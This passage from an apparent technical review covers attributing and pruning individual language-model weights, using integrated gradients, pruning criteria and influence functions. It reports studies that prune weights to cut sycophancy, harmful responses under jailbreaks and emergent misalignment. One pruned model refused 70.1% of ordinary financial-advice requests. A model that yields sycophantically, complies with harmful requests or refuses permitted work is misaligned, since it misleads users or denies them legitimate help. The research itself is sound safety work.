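Removing 1% of the weights raises the loss as much as removing the single weight in the concentrated case, and almost all of the increase comes from interactions between pairs of removed weights. If half of the removed weights had the opposite sign, these pair terms would instead cancel the curvature terms.

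Shapira and colleagues conclude that sparse pruning is safest when the strongest curvature lies in a few directions that each involve many weights. Pruning loses this advantage when the curvature is equal in every direction. If the curvature in the example were 100 in every direction, each zeroed weight would add 50 to the loss.

Recomputing the scores after each removal can reveal some interactions. Suppose the weights in min(1, w₁ + w₂) are both 0.9. Both score 0 at first because their sum is above the cap. Removing w₁ brings the output down to 0.9, below the cap, and the new score for w₂ correctly predicts that removing it too will lower the output by 0.9. Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon both alternate between scoring and deleting in this way. Removing 1,000 weights one at a time from a language model would require computing gradients over the whole scoring dataset 1,000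 times.

### Following weights down to zero

Integrated gradients deal with saturated inputs by averaging the slope along a path, and the same idea works for weights. If one weight shrinks from w to 0 while all the others stay fixed, its path score is

−w × ∫₀¹ ∂L/∂w(αw) dα = L(w = 0) − L(w)

When only one weight changes along the integrated-gradients path, there is no joint effect to divide among weights. The score therefore equals the effect of zeroing that weight, apart from the error of approximating the integral with a finite number of steps.

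For the confident token, four steps with the slope taken in the middle of each already come close:

| Weight | Probability of the correct token | Size of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6.125 | 99.8% | 0.002 |
| 4.375 | 98.8% | 0.012 |
| 2.625 | 93.2% | 0.068 |
| 0.875 | 70.6% | 0.294 |

Multiplying the average slope, 0.094, by 7 gives 0.659, about 5% below the true increase of 0.692. More than three quarters of the estimate comes from the last step, where the weight is furthest from its trained value. The gradient at the trained weight reflects almost none of that contribution.

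With enough steps, a path gives the right total in all four examples:

| Target and intervention | True change | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, θ from 3 to 0 | +4.5 | 0 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| min(1, wx), w from 2 to 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Loss on the confident token, w from 7 to 0 | +0.692 | +0.006 | +0.029 | +0.692 |
| min(1, w₁ + w₂), both from 1 to 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

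In the last row, both weights have to move together. If only w₁ moves, the output stays at 1 and the path score is 0, which is correct for removing w₁ alone. If both shrink at the same rate, the output stays at 1 for the first half of the path and falls to 0 over the second half, so each weight gets half the credit for the fall.

The product w₁w₂, which needs both weights, shows the opposite pattern. The table gives the fall in the output, with both weights starting at 1:

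| Function | Removing w₁ alone | Removing both | Path scores, one weight at a time | Path scores, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, w₁ + w₂) | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| w₁w₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

Integrating along a separate path for each weight gives the effect of removing that weight alone, but these effects can sum to less or more than the effect of removing both weights together. Scores from a joint path sum to the combined effect but, as with inputs, don't match the effect of removing either weight alone. A paper that reports "integrated gradients over weights" should therefore specify which weights moved together.

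Shrinking all the weights together has another drawback. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by α multiplies the output by α^L. With 30 layers, reducing every weight by 10% leaves only about 4% of the output, so the output is close to zero along most of the path.

For such a network, the joint path doesn't change the ranking of the weights. If the scalar target is the output, each weight's gradient at point α on the path is its original gradient times α to the power L − 1, where L is the number of layers. The average of that factor from 0 to 1 is 1/L, so every joint path score is the ordinary weight-times-gradient score divided by L. A joint path therefore doesn't always improve on the ordinary score. Language models contain normalisation, softmax and other operations that break this scaling, and a loss is not proportional to the output, so their rankings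 can change.

A path could instead shrink only a selected set of, say, 1,000 weights and leave the rest of the model intact. The scores would add up to the effect of zeroing that set, and each score would be one weight's share of the effect. Researchers could not use these scores to select the set, because only weights already in it would have scores.

### What happened in image classifiers

Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022) used a path of this kind in *SInGE* to prune image classifiers. They repeatedly multiplied the weights of one neuron at a time by a number just below 1. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the number was 0.95, so it takes 90 multiplications to shrink the weights to 1% of their size. At each step they multiplied the length of the neuron's weight vector by the length of its gradient, and they summed these products to get the neuron's score. They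 removed the lowest-scoring neuron and recomputed the scores before removing the next.

The classifier was a ResNet-56, which had an accuracy of 93.46% before pruning:

| Parameters removed | Accuracy with magnitude times gradient | Accuracy with the integrated version |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 92.36% | 93.23% |
| 85% | 90.28% | 92.80% |
| 90% | 10.00% | 85.38% |

At 90% sparsity, the single-gradient criterion reduced the network to chance accuracy, while the integrated version kept most of its accuracy. The gap was much smaller at the other two levels. The paper says these results were measured without fine-tuning, but elsewhere it reports the same 85.38% as the accuracy after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning during pruning. The 90% comparison may therefore not isolate the effect of the criterion.

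The *SInGE* criterion also differs from true integrated gradients because it adds up absolute changes in the loss along the path, and so lacks completeness. Consider the loss (w − 1)² at w = 2. As the weight shrinks to zero, the loss falls from 1 to 0 and then rises back to 1. A signed path score gives the net change, which is 0, while the absolute-value score counts both the fall and the rise as positive and gives 2.

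For a neuron with several weights, using lengths also discards the angle between the weights and the gradient. If the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (4, −3), the signed products are 12 and −12, which sum to 0, but the product of the lengths is 25. Using lengths is cautious because a neuron scores low only if removing it barely disturbs the output at any point as its weights go to zero. That suits pruning to reduce a model's size, but the score can't show whether removing a neuron would strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

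Integrated gradients did less well in a later comparison. Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly (2023), in *SAFER*, trained many small networks on a simple two-class problem and tested whether various scores could rank the layers by importance. When they set random weights to zero in networks without skip connections, 76% of the rankings from weight times gradient were correct, compared with 59% from integrated gradients. No method was satisfactory on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The integrated gradients score in this test averaged the gradients along the path without multiplying by the weight, so it left out the displacement. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that formula than against path methods in general.

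Payne and colleagues object that some earlier methods for scoring neurons integrate along a path through the inputs and never vary the weights. Their product-space method draws inputs from the training data and weights from a ball around their current values, then averages the gradient over the combinations. The pruning tests mainly used 32 samples of each.

This average doesn't estimate the effect of zeroing a weight, because the method samples around the current value rather than along the path to zero, and doesn't multiply by the weight. In the one-parameter model, the slope of the average loss is θ − 3, which averages to zero over any interval centred on 3. The score is therefore zero, although zeroing θ raises the average loss by 4.5. In min(1, wx), sampling w between 1.5 and 2.5 gives an average slope of 0. Sampling between 0 and 4 gives ¼, because the output is below its cap in only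 a quarter of that range. Even multiplied by the weight of 2, this predicts a fall of ½ instead of 1.

Payne and colleagues also measure the gradient's variance across the samples, which does respond to curvature. In the one-parameter model, this variance is r²/3 over an interval of radius r. When they pruned two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, both the average gradient and its variance identified important weights at all three radii they tried. Two other measures, based on how consistently the gradients point in one direction, depended more on the radius. One of them selected important weights with a large radius and unimportant ones with a small radius.

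The method could also target a single class. Payne and colleagues chose weights using inputs from only that class. Removing those weights reduced the class's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to zero, while the F1 score on the whole dataset stayed at about 0.60. The scores therefore identified weights that mattered more to one class than to the others, although they did not predict how much removing a weight would change the output.

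### Costs and tests on language models

The cost of each approach depends on the number of weights, n, and the number of steps on the path, N. For a fixed batch of text:

| Method | Change it estimates | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight times gradient | Zeroing each weight alone | 1 backward pass |
| Optimal Brain Damage | Zeroing each weight alone, at a minimum of the loss | About the same as 1 gradient |
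| Optimal Brain Surgeon | Removing one weight and adjusting the others | Proportional to n² per training example |
| Joint path | Each weight's share of the effect of zeroing all of them | N backward passes |
| Separate paths | Zeroing each weight alone | N backward passes per weight |
| Actual ablation | Zeroing each weight alone | 1 forward pass per weight |

As with attention heads, integrating gradients along a separate path for each weight makes no practical sense, because a single forward pass with that weight set to zero measures the same effect exactly. Neither method is feasible for every weight in a model with eight billion of them. Testing the 1,000 highest-scoring weights one at a time is manageable, at 1,000 forward passes per batch. This would expose errors in those scores, but it would not find important weights whose scores were too low.

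Individual ablations would still miss interactions. *Matryoshka attribution* notes that a complete account of n components requires testing every subset, which takes 2ⁿ forward passes (1,024 for ten components).

Researchers have also applied path scores to the weights of large language models for changes other than zeroing a weight. *IGU-LoRA* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them during fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and learns a small update to each weight matrix. The path shrinks the update to zero, so its baseline is the model before fine-tuning. The scores help decide which parts of the update to keep.

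With 20 steps, the full calculation takes 21 gradient evaluations per batch. To save time, Cui and colleagues sample one intermediate point per batch and combine its gradient with those at the two ends. As printed, their formula gives the two ends half the total weight, compared with 5% in the full calculation, so it is a rough substitute for the path average.

The method worked well for its purpose in models of up to eight billion parameters, although the path added little. On a small Qwen model, average accuracy on two benchmarks was 58.31% with the path and 57.82% without it. Training took 0.87 hours, compared with 0.73 for a similar method that uses a single gradient and 0.42 for ordinary LoRA. Because training continued after each cut, these results don't show how well the scores predicted a cut's immediate effect.

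*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) scores individual weights in language models along a path that moves the activations from their values on one prompt to their values on another, as in EAP-IG, while the weights stay fixed. The paper does not assume completeness for these scores. As a check, it zeroes the 10,000 highest-ranked weights and measures the change in the loss. This intervention differs from the change of prompt that produced the ranking.

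The path and the intervention match most closely in *Matryoshka attribution*, which compares a Llama model before and after instruction tuning. The path runs between the two sets of weights, and the intervention resets the highest-scoring rows of the weight matrices to their values before tuning. The aim was to find the changes that made the model refuse some requests while leaving its other abilities intact.

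The path scores preserved accuracy less well than a learned mask, which the researchers trained to choose rows that work well together. When both methods reset 1% of the weights in the eight-billion-parameter model, accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 74.7% to 47.5% with the path scores, but only to 71.7% with the mask. When both reset 2% in a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 29.5% to 10.5% with the path scores and to 28.5% with the mask.

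After a single training step, the mask's scores are on average equivalent to integrated gradients. Further training adjusts them to account for the effects of resetting many rows at once, so the mask's advantage suggests that interactions between weights matter in practice. The experiment did not include a single-gradient score, so it can't show whether integrating along the path was better than weight times gradient.

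None of these three experiments scores a language model's pretrained weights using gradients along a path to zero, then compares those scores with the measured effects of zeroing the weights. The evidence that using such a path improves on using a single gradient comes from toy models, where the improvement can be proved, and from image classifiers, where the results are mixed.

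## What weight scores have revealed in generative models

Behaviour-targeted attribution and pruning (B-TAP) uses weight-times-gradient scores to find weights that support one behaviour, sets them to zero and measures what else changes. Orgad and colleagues developed the procedure to study harmful responses, and Shapira and colleagues applied it to sycophancy. Both teams use a single gradient per weight, which doesn't account for curvature or interactions between weights, so they can select the wrong weights. However, they measured every reported effect by setting the selected weights to zero.

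### Choosing 1,000 weights out of billions

Shapira and colleagues worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and selected a separate set of weights for each. Only weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices were eligible. The selection had six steps:

1. Build a pruning set of sycophantic answers. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that both models answered correctly and added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong option or doubted the right one. They kept 512 cases per model in which the model gave in. Half of the remarks came with the question and half came after the model had answered.
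2. Build a preservation set of 512 examples of behaviour to keep. Half were general instructions with reference answers, and half were factual questions with no remark from the user.
3. Score every eligible weight on both sets. The pruning score is the average signed score, and the preservation score is the average absolute score.
4. In each matrix, exclude the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores. In a matrix of 16 million weights, this protects 800.
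5. Rank the remaining weights within each matrix by pruning score, convert the ranks to percentiles, and pool the percentiles from all the matrices.
6. Set the 1,000 weights with the highest percentiles to zero, all at once.

The percentiles matter because raw scores can be much larger in some matrices than in others. Suppose the top scores are 100, 90 and 80 in one matrix and 4, 3 and 2 in another of the same size. If two weights are to be removed, ranking by raw score takes both from the first matrix, while ranking by percentile takes the top weight from each. The rule therefore removes roughly the same fraction of every matrix, about one weight in ten million, and spreads the removed weights over many layers.

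### Less sycophancy, but also less useful updating

The main measure is the flip rate, the percentage of questions on which the user's remark makes the model abandon its correct answer. Shapira and colleagues tested the model on questions not used to select the weights, on a fully held-out dataset (OpenBookQA), and under new kinds of pressure. As a control, they zeroed 1,000 random weights from the same matrices, with about the same magnitudes as the selected weights.

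| Test | Llama: original | Llama: selected weights zeroed | Llama: random weights zeroed | Qwen: original | Qwen: selected weights zeroed | Qwen: random weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same remarks | 57.4% | 37.5% | 57.4% | 51.3% | 29.4% | 50.8% |
| Held-out dataset, same remarks | 58.9% | 39.0% | 58.9% | 52.4% | 31.7% | 52.4% |
| User pushes back after the answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 84.7% | 38.1% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
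| User gives an argument | 89.7% | 55.4% | 89.3% | 72.1% | 45.5% | 72.6% |

Pruning lowered the flip rate by roughly a third or more in every row, while the random control changed it by half a point at most. The scores therefore identified weights that matter for this behaviour. However, the experiment tests the 1,000 weights as a group and doesn't compare each weight's predicted rise in loss with the measured one.

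Both models mostly kept their general abilities. Across twelve tests of reading, knowledge, programming and learning from examples, neither model's score fell by more than 3.7 percentage points. Some of the small losses may be real. Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 67.9% to 64.3%, whereas zeroing random weights instead lowered it only to 67.5%.

A much simpler remedy, a system prompt asking the model not to be overly agreeable, reduced some forms of sycophancy further. It lowered Llama's flip rate in the first row of the table to 21.8%. But it also lowered accuracy on a trivia test from 62.4% to 37.2%, and the flip rate was still 79.2% when the user gave an argument.

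A model that ignored every claim in its prompt would also have a low flip rate. Shapira and colleagues therefore attributed claims to professors, textbooks and other sources described as reliable. In some cases the model's first answer was wrong and the source gave the right one. The table shows how far each claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported, before and after pruning:

| Claim | Llama | Qwen |
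|---|---|---|
| User gives a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| User gives the right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| Reliable source gives a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Reliable source gives the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

A shift of 5.59 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 270, and a shift of 3.63 by about 38. In Llama, pruning cut the effect of correct claims from reliable sources by 53% and that of the user's wrong claims by 35%. In Qwen, the reductions were 25% and 42%, respectively. Both models also became worse at accepting good corrections.

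The models kept their general ability to learn from a prompt. Another test replaced category names in the prompt with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had to work out what the words meant from a few examples. Accuracy on the two versions of this task changed by between −2 and +6 points, with only 100 questions in each.

Shapira and colleagues deliberately left corrections from reliable sources out of the preservation set, so it did not directly protect the weights that handle them. If pruning for sycophancy also weakened useful updating, this would suggest that the two behaviours share weights. Adding good corrections to the preservation set might make the intervention more selective, but the experiment doesn't test this.

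The pruned weights did not support every kind of sycophancy, because removing them did not make either model's feedback on users' arguments, poems and mathematics less flattering on average.

### Do the two behaviours select the same weights?

Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection with a new pruning set in which only reliable sources made claims. They measured how many of the 1,000 weights were also in the original selection.

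| Compared with the sycophancy selection | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy again, with different examples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| Claims from reliable sources | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| Trivia questions with no claims | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Two random selections of 1,000 weights from several billion would almost never share one, so an overlap of 30 to 39% is far above chance. The first row gives a practical ceiling, because the weights selected for the same behaviour differ somewhat when the examples change. Relative to that ceiling, reliable sources recover a little under half of the reproducible weights.

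The trivia control leaves another explanation possible. Its questions had open answers, while the sycophancy and reliable-source questions both asked for an option letter. Some of the shared weights might therefore help the model choose any letter mentioned in the prompt, whoever mentioned it. The preservation set includes multiple-choice questions, which should protect the weights needed for that format in general, but none of those questions contains a claim. A control that mentions a letter without endorsing it would distinguish between these explanations.

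### Harmful responses

Orgad and colleagues applied B-TAP to three models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their pruning set had 412 harmful requests with compliant responses, and their preservation set had 412 ordinary instructions. They removed about 0.0005 to 0.001% of each model's parameters. In the smallest model this was 40,000 to 80,000 weights, at least 40 times as many as in the sycophancy study.

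They also used validation examples to choose how many weights to protect and how many to consider for pruning. They looked for the settings that kept the most factual accuracy while making the model's responses nearly harmless.

A model can seem harmless because it refuses more often, even if it hasn't lost any ability. The researchers therefore tested the models with jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. An automated classifier scored each response from 0 to 1 based on whether it complied and how specific and useful its harmful content was.

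On validation requests, harmfulness under the strongest of the main attacks fell by 82 to 95% at settings that lowered trivia accuracy by at most five percentage points. On a separate collection of requests, the smallest model's harmfulness score under the same attack fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. Different settings may explain part of the gap, but the smaller reduction is the better guide to new requests. Under five other types of attack, the reported reductions ranged from 32% to more than 99%, depending on the model and the attack.

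Pruning weights selected for one type of harm also reduced other types. For example, pruning weights selected using only malware requests reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. To make the test fair, the researchers removed any example used to select the weights that also belonged to the category being tested. The weight sets for different harm categories overlapped substantially, but they shared almost no weights with a set selected on trivia questions.

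The pruned models kept most of their general abilities, and their ability to follow instructions declined the most. The damage was more obvious on harmless questions about topics close to those that models learn to refuse. The pruned Llama model refused 70.1% of ordinary requests for financial advice, up from 2.3%. The two Qwen models often apologised first but still answered almost all of these requests. Standard benchmarks can miss side effects like these because they contain few such questions.

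### Two controls and a capability that B-TAP could not isolate

Orgad and colleagues also zeroed random weights matched to the selected ones in magnitude and location, which had essentially no effect on harmfulness or general ability. This control shows that the choice of weights matters, but it is an easy baseline to beat because most individual weights in a large model have little effect.

A stricter control kept the top-ranked weights and removed a similar number from just below them in the ranking. This reduced harmfulness, but less than removing the top-ranked weights. The difference was modest in Llama and larger in the Qwen models. In Llama, removing the next-ranked weights also harmed instruction following more than removing the top-ranked ones. The ranking is therefore informative even among highly ranked weights, but the behaviour doesn't depend on a sharply bounded set of weights.

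Its weights were also spread through the model. In Llama, zeroing only the selected weights within eight consecutive layers out of 32 lowered harmfulness from 0.67 to 0.61 at best, while zeroing the full set lowered it to 0.35.

B-TAP failed to isolate factual knowledge. Orgad and colleagues used the answers to 1,000 trivia questions as the pruning set and tried a range of settings. In all three models, factual accuracy and the ability to produce harmful responses declined roughly in proportion. This shows that the method doesn't automatically find separate weights for whatever behaviour it targets. Factual recall may rely on weights that many other abilities also depend on.

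Training also affects how separable a behaviour is. When pruning was allowed to lower trivia accuracy by at most five points, it reduced harmfulness under one attack by 92% in the instruction-tuned Llama model but by only 48% in the version before that tuning. Orgad and colleagues attribute the difference to alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, among other things. They acknowledge that it would take a controlled experiment to separate the effect of alignment training from that of additional training in general.

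The pruning results have been interpreted as evidence that the selected weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful responses. Removing these weights reduces the behaviour, but keeping only them and zeroing the rest breaks the model, because a harmful response also needs the grammar, vocabulary and knowledge that ordinary responses use. The weights are only partly necessary, since some harmful responses remained after pruning. Later training restored much of the behaviour, which suggests that pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge.

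### Preventing a behaviour that has not been learned yet

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly elsewhere. For example, a model trained to give dangerous medical advice might recommend stealing from a spouse when a user asks about a troubled marriage. Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning a model before this training could stop the bad behaviour from spreading.

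They used three sets of 6,000 examples: bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each set, they trained a model on 5,000 examples and had it answer the prompts from the other 1,000. They used these answers to select weights, zeroed those weights in the original model, and then trained the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in every model and domain tested. In most cases, pruning weights selected in one domain also reduced it after training in another. Pruning random weights had no such effect, and pruning weights selected for harmful responses helped only occasionally. The pruned models learned the narrow bad behaviour just as well as unpruned ones, so pruning had not simply blocked learning. Pruning had harmful side effects in some cases. For example, removing the weights selected for extreme sports from the 14-billion-parameter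 Qwen model significantly reduced its programming ability.

The score estimates only the immediate effect of zeroing a weight, not what the model will learn from thousands of later training steps, so this result goes beyond that estimate. The experiment shows that the scores were useful for finding these weights, but it doesn't confirm the first-order estimate.

### Why similar scores can also wreck a model

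The B-TAP models kept most of their abilities, but when Datta and colleagues masked about 1,500 of LLaMA3.2-3B's weights (0.5 in every million), its performance fell close to zero on most of the four tests, which covered programming, mathematics and common sense. This happened whether they masked the weights with the highest scores or those with the lowest.

Other models also broke down. With 8,000 weights masked, Qwen3-4B answered a question about sharing $20 by repeating the name "Greg". In another version, it wrote a fluent answer but divided the money among three people instead of four. When the researchers masked the same number of weights, chosen by weight size or gradient size alone, the model answered correctly. They did not test a random mask. The random controls in the B-TAP studies suggest it would have had little effect, but those studies used different models.

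The number of weights can't explain why these models collapsed when the B-TAP models did not. Orgad and colleagues removed 5 to 10 weights in every million, at least ten times the fraction that Datta and colleagues masked in LLaMA3.2-3B. The studies differ in several other ways:

| | Shapira and colleagues | Orgad and colleagues | Datta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text used for the scores | Sycophantic answers | Harmful responses | Examples of the task being tested |
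| Preservation set | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choice of weights | Highest percentiles within matrices | Highest scores, with tuned cut-offs | Highest or lowest scores in the whole model |
| Weights zeroed per million | About 0.1 | 5 to 10 | 0.5 for LLaMA3.2-3B |
| General ability | Mostly intact | Mostly intact | Close to zero on most tests |

The missing preservation set is the most likely explanation. Suppose one weight helps with all fluent text and scores 10 on harmful responses and 12 on ordinary ones. Another helps mainly with harmful responses and scores 4 on those and 0.1 on ordinary ones. Ranking by the pruning score alone removes the general weight first. With a preservation set, the procedure keeps that weight and removes the narrower one.

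The preservation score is also very similar to the score that led to the collapse. Datta and colleagues found severe damage when they selected weights from either end of the ranking, and also when they used a separate ranking by absolute score. A preservation set excludes exactly the weights with large absolute scores on ordinary tasks.

For Llama, Orgad and colleagues considered the top 0.004% of weights by pruning score, but they report removing no more than about 0.001% of a model's parameters. If both figures apply to Llama, the preservation set must have protected most of the candidates. Many of the weights that contributed most to harmful responses would then have been important for ordinary responses too.

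The text used for scoring may add to the difference. Datta and colleagues scored weights on the same kind of task they used to measure the damage, so the collapse on that task from masking the highest-scoring weights is partly expected. Masking the lowest-scoring weights should have improved performance, so the choice of text can't explain why performance collapsed then too.

Ranking all the model's weights together may also matter. Most of the weights that Datta and colleagues selected were in the last layers, while percentile ranking spreads the selection over all layers. Removing many weights from one layer could cause larger interactions, or damage a step that every output must pass through. Ranking by raw scores also favours matrices where all the scores are large, even if no individual weight stands out.

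The tests are a less likely explanation. All three studies included HumanEval+, a set of short problems that the model must solve by writing working code. Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.0% on it before the sycophancy pruning and 64.6% afterwards. However, Datta and colleagues used different models and trained them on related tasks first. Smaller models may also have fewer redundant weights.

These explanations are all inferences, because none of the three studies removes only the preservation set or changes only the ranking rule. A direct test would repeat the masking experiment on one model with and without a preservation set, and with both kinds of ranking.

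Even without that test, the collapse shows why a large drop in a behaviour is weak evidence of a specialised mechanism. A model that can only repeat "Greg" also produces no sycophantic or harmful answers. The B-TAP studies avoid this problem by measuring other abilities after pruning, but the refusals of financial advice show that benchmarks can still miss damage.

### Masks for unlearning in image generators

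In image generation, a weight score can also determine which weights to retrain. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training examples, or of a whole concept, from a trained model. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients to choose which weights unlearning may change, in both image classifiers and diffusion models.

Unlearning a concept in a diffusion model aims to stop the model from producing the unwanted content while keeping its other images as good as before. The standard for comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted examples, but retraining a large image generator takes too much compute.

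Methods designed for classifiers had trouble removing one class from a generative model while preserving the others. Fan and colleagues tried to make a small diffusion model forget the class "airplane" while still drawing cars, birds, horses and trucks. Training the model on wrong labels for the airplane images damaged the other classes, as did reversing ordinary training by increasing the loss on those images. After fine-tuning on the remaining images, with or without pushing many weights towards zero, the model could still draw airplanes.

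SalUn computes the gradient of a loss on the examples to be forgotten and selects the weights with the largest gradients. An unlearning method then updates only those weights. SalUn's score for each weight does not multiply the gradient by the weight.

Leaving out the weight makes sense because SalUn doesn't set weights to zero. In ordinary gradient descent, a training step changes each weight by −η times its gradient g, where η is a small step size. To first order, each weight then lowers the training loss by

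η · g²

so the weights with the largest gradients contribute most to that step, whatever their current size. For example, a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 20 has a product of 0.2, and a weight of 5 with a gradient of 0.5 has a product of 2.5. Zeroing the second weight should have the larger effect. But in a training step with η = 0.001, the first weight lowers the loss by 0.4 and the second by only 0.00025. This argument applies to a single step on the loss used for scoring, and unlearning usually takes many steps, often on a different loss.

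Fan and colleagues report that SalUn prevented a diffusion model from generating harmful images with nearly 100% success, better than two earlier methods for erasing concepts. When used to make classifiers forget randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images, SalUn came within 0.2% of retraining from scratch. Adding SalUn's mask to an unlearning method based on influence functions also made that method's results less sensitive to the choice of settings.

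A mask might work because it picks out the weights that hold the unwanted information, or only because it leaves many weights unchanged and so limits the damage to everything else. Comparing it with a random mask of the same size can separate these explanations, since the random mask also limits the damage but doesn't target those weights.

Random masks had almost no effect in either B-TAP study, but they might have more effect in unlearning. Zeroing is a fixed change, so it has little effect unless the behaviour already depends on those weights. Training can adjust the weights the mask leaves free until the model meets its new objective, and many different sets of weights may allow this. If so, successful unlearning with a mask is weaker evidence of where a model stored a concept than a selective loss of behaviour after zeroing.

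## Influence functions: estimating the effect of a training example

Unlearning aims to match a model retrained without certain examples. An influence function estimates the effect of that retraining without running it. It estimates how far the weights would shift and how that shift would change the scalar target.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how strongly a few unusual observations can affect an estimate. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) credits the idea to the statistician Frank Hampel, who published it in 1974. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced it to deep learning.

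### From a zero gradient to a score

Let ℓⱼ(w) be the loss on training example j, and suppose training has found the weights w that minimise the average loss over n examples. Now give example j a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w) + ε · ℓⱼ(w)

The best weights now depend on ε, so call them w(ε). At a minimum the gradient is zero, whatever the value of ε:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(w(ε)) + ε · ∇ℓⱼ(w(ε)) = 0

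Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to 0. The first term becomes H · dw/dε, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. The second becomes ∇ℓⱼ, because everything else in it still has a factor of ε. Solving for the shift in the weights gives

dw/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓⱼ

Removing the example takes away its whole share of the average, so ε = −1/n. The estimated displacement is therefore (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓⱼ, and multiplying it by the gradient of the scalar target F gives the influence score:

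F(w₋ⱼ) − F(w) ≈ (1/n) ∇Fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓⱼ

Removing a training example moves the weights along its gradient, the direction that raises its loss. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training points to this change, which is weak in directions where moving the weights hardly affects their loss. They also note that examples with a high loss have more influence, so outliers can dominate a model.

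With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing the example raises the target. If the target is the loss on a query (the response to be explained), a positive score means the example helped. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that Koh and Liang's score has the opposite sign, because it is the derivative for adding weight to the example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* also uses the derivative for adding weight, but its target is a log-probability instead of a loss. The two sign changes cancel, so helpful examples have positive scores there too.

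### Removing one of three observations

Training the one-parameter model on 1, 2 and 6 gives θ = 3. The slope of the loss on an observation y is θ − y, and the curvature is 1 for every observation, so H = 1. The query is a new observation of 5, which has a loss of 2 and a slope of −2.

The loss on the observation 6 has a slope of −3, so removing that observation should shift θ by ⅓ × (−3) = −1. The query loss has a slope of −2, so its predicted change is (−2) × (−1) = 2. Retraining without the observation gives θ = 1.5, and the query loss rises from 2 to 6.125, an increase of 4.125.

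| Observation removed | Predicted θ | True θ | Predicted change in query loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 4 | −1.33 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.5 | −0.67 | −0.875 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 | +2 | +4.125 |

The predictions have the right signs and order, but all are too small in magnitude. They also sum to zero, which always happens at an exact minimum because the training gradients sum to zero there. Influence scores therefore don't divide up a total as integrated gradients do.

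The gap of 2.125 for the observation 6 has two causes. The first is that the formula uses the curvature of all three observations, although only two remain after the removal. This accounts for 1 of the gap, because the first-order estimate would have been 3 with the true shift of −1.5. The other 1.125 comes from the curvature of the query loss, ½ × 1.5².

Both errors shrink in larger datasets. With 1,000 copies of each observation, the estimated increase in query loss from removing a single 6 is 0.002, and the true increase is 0.0020012.

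*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects the first error by recomputing the curvature without the removed example. In many simple models, this only requires dividing the estimated shift by 1 − h, where h is the example's share of the curvature. Here h is ⅓, so the estimated shift of −1 becomes −1.5, the correct value.

Zeroing the parameter instead of removing the observation gives a different answer for the same query:

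| Intervention | Slope of query loss | Estimated shift in θ | True shift | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the observation 6 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | +2 | +4.125 |
| Set θ to zero | −2 | −3 | −3 | +6 | +10.5 |

The two rows have the same query gradient and differ only in displacement. For zeroing, the displacement is exact, so the entire error of 4.5 comes from the curvature of the query loss.

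### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum. Suppose it stops early, at θ = 2. Retraining to convergence without the observation 6 gives 1.5, a shift of −0.5. This shift combines an increase of 1 from finishing the training with a decrease of 1.5 from removing the observation. The influence formula gives −1.33, which is much closer to the effect of the removal than to the combined shift.

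The formula also requires an invertible Hessian. If we replace θ with the sum of two parameters, a + b, every pair that sums to 3 is a minimum, so the loss is flat along the line a + b = 3 and the Hessian has no inverse. The training example still has a well-defined effect on the sum, but not on a alone. Large networks have many flat directions, and if training has not converged, the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

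The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix G and add damping. G includes the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs with respect to the weights. For common losses, it never has negative curvature. Damping adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so the method inverts G + λI, where I is the identity matrix.

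Damping mainly affects flat directions, where the curvature is low. With λ = 0.01, the inverse of a curvature of 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to 99, while the inverse of a curvature of 1 falls only from 1 to 0.99. A damped score therefore includes little of the shift that the undamped formula predicts in flat directions.

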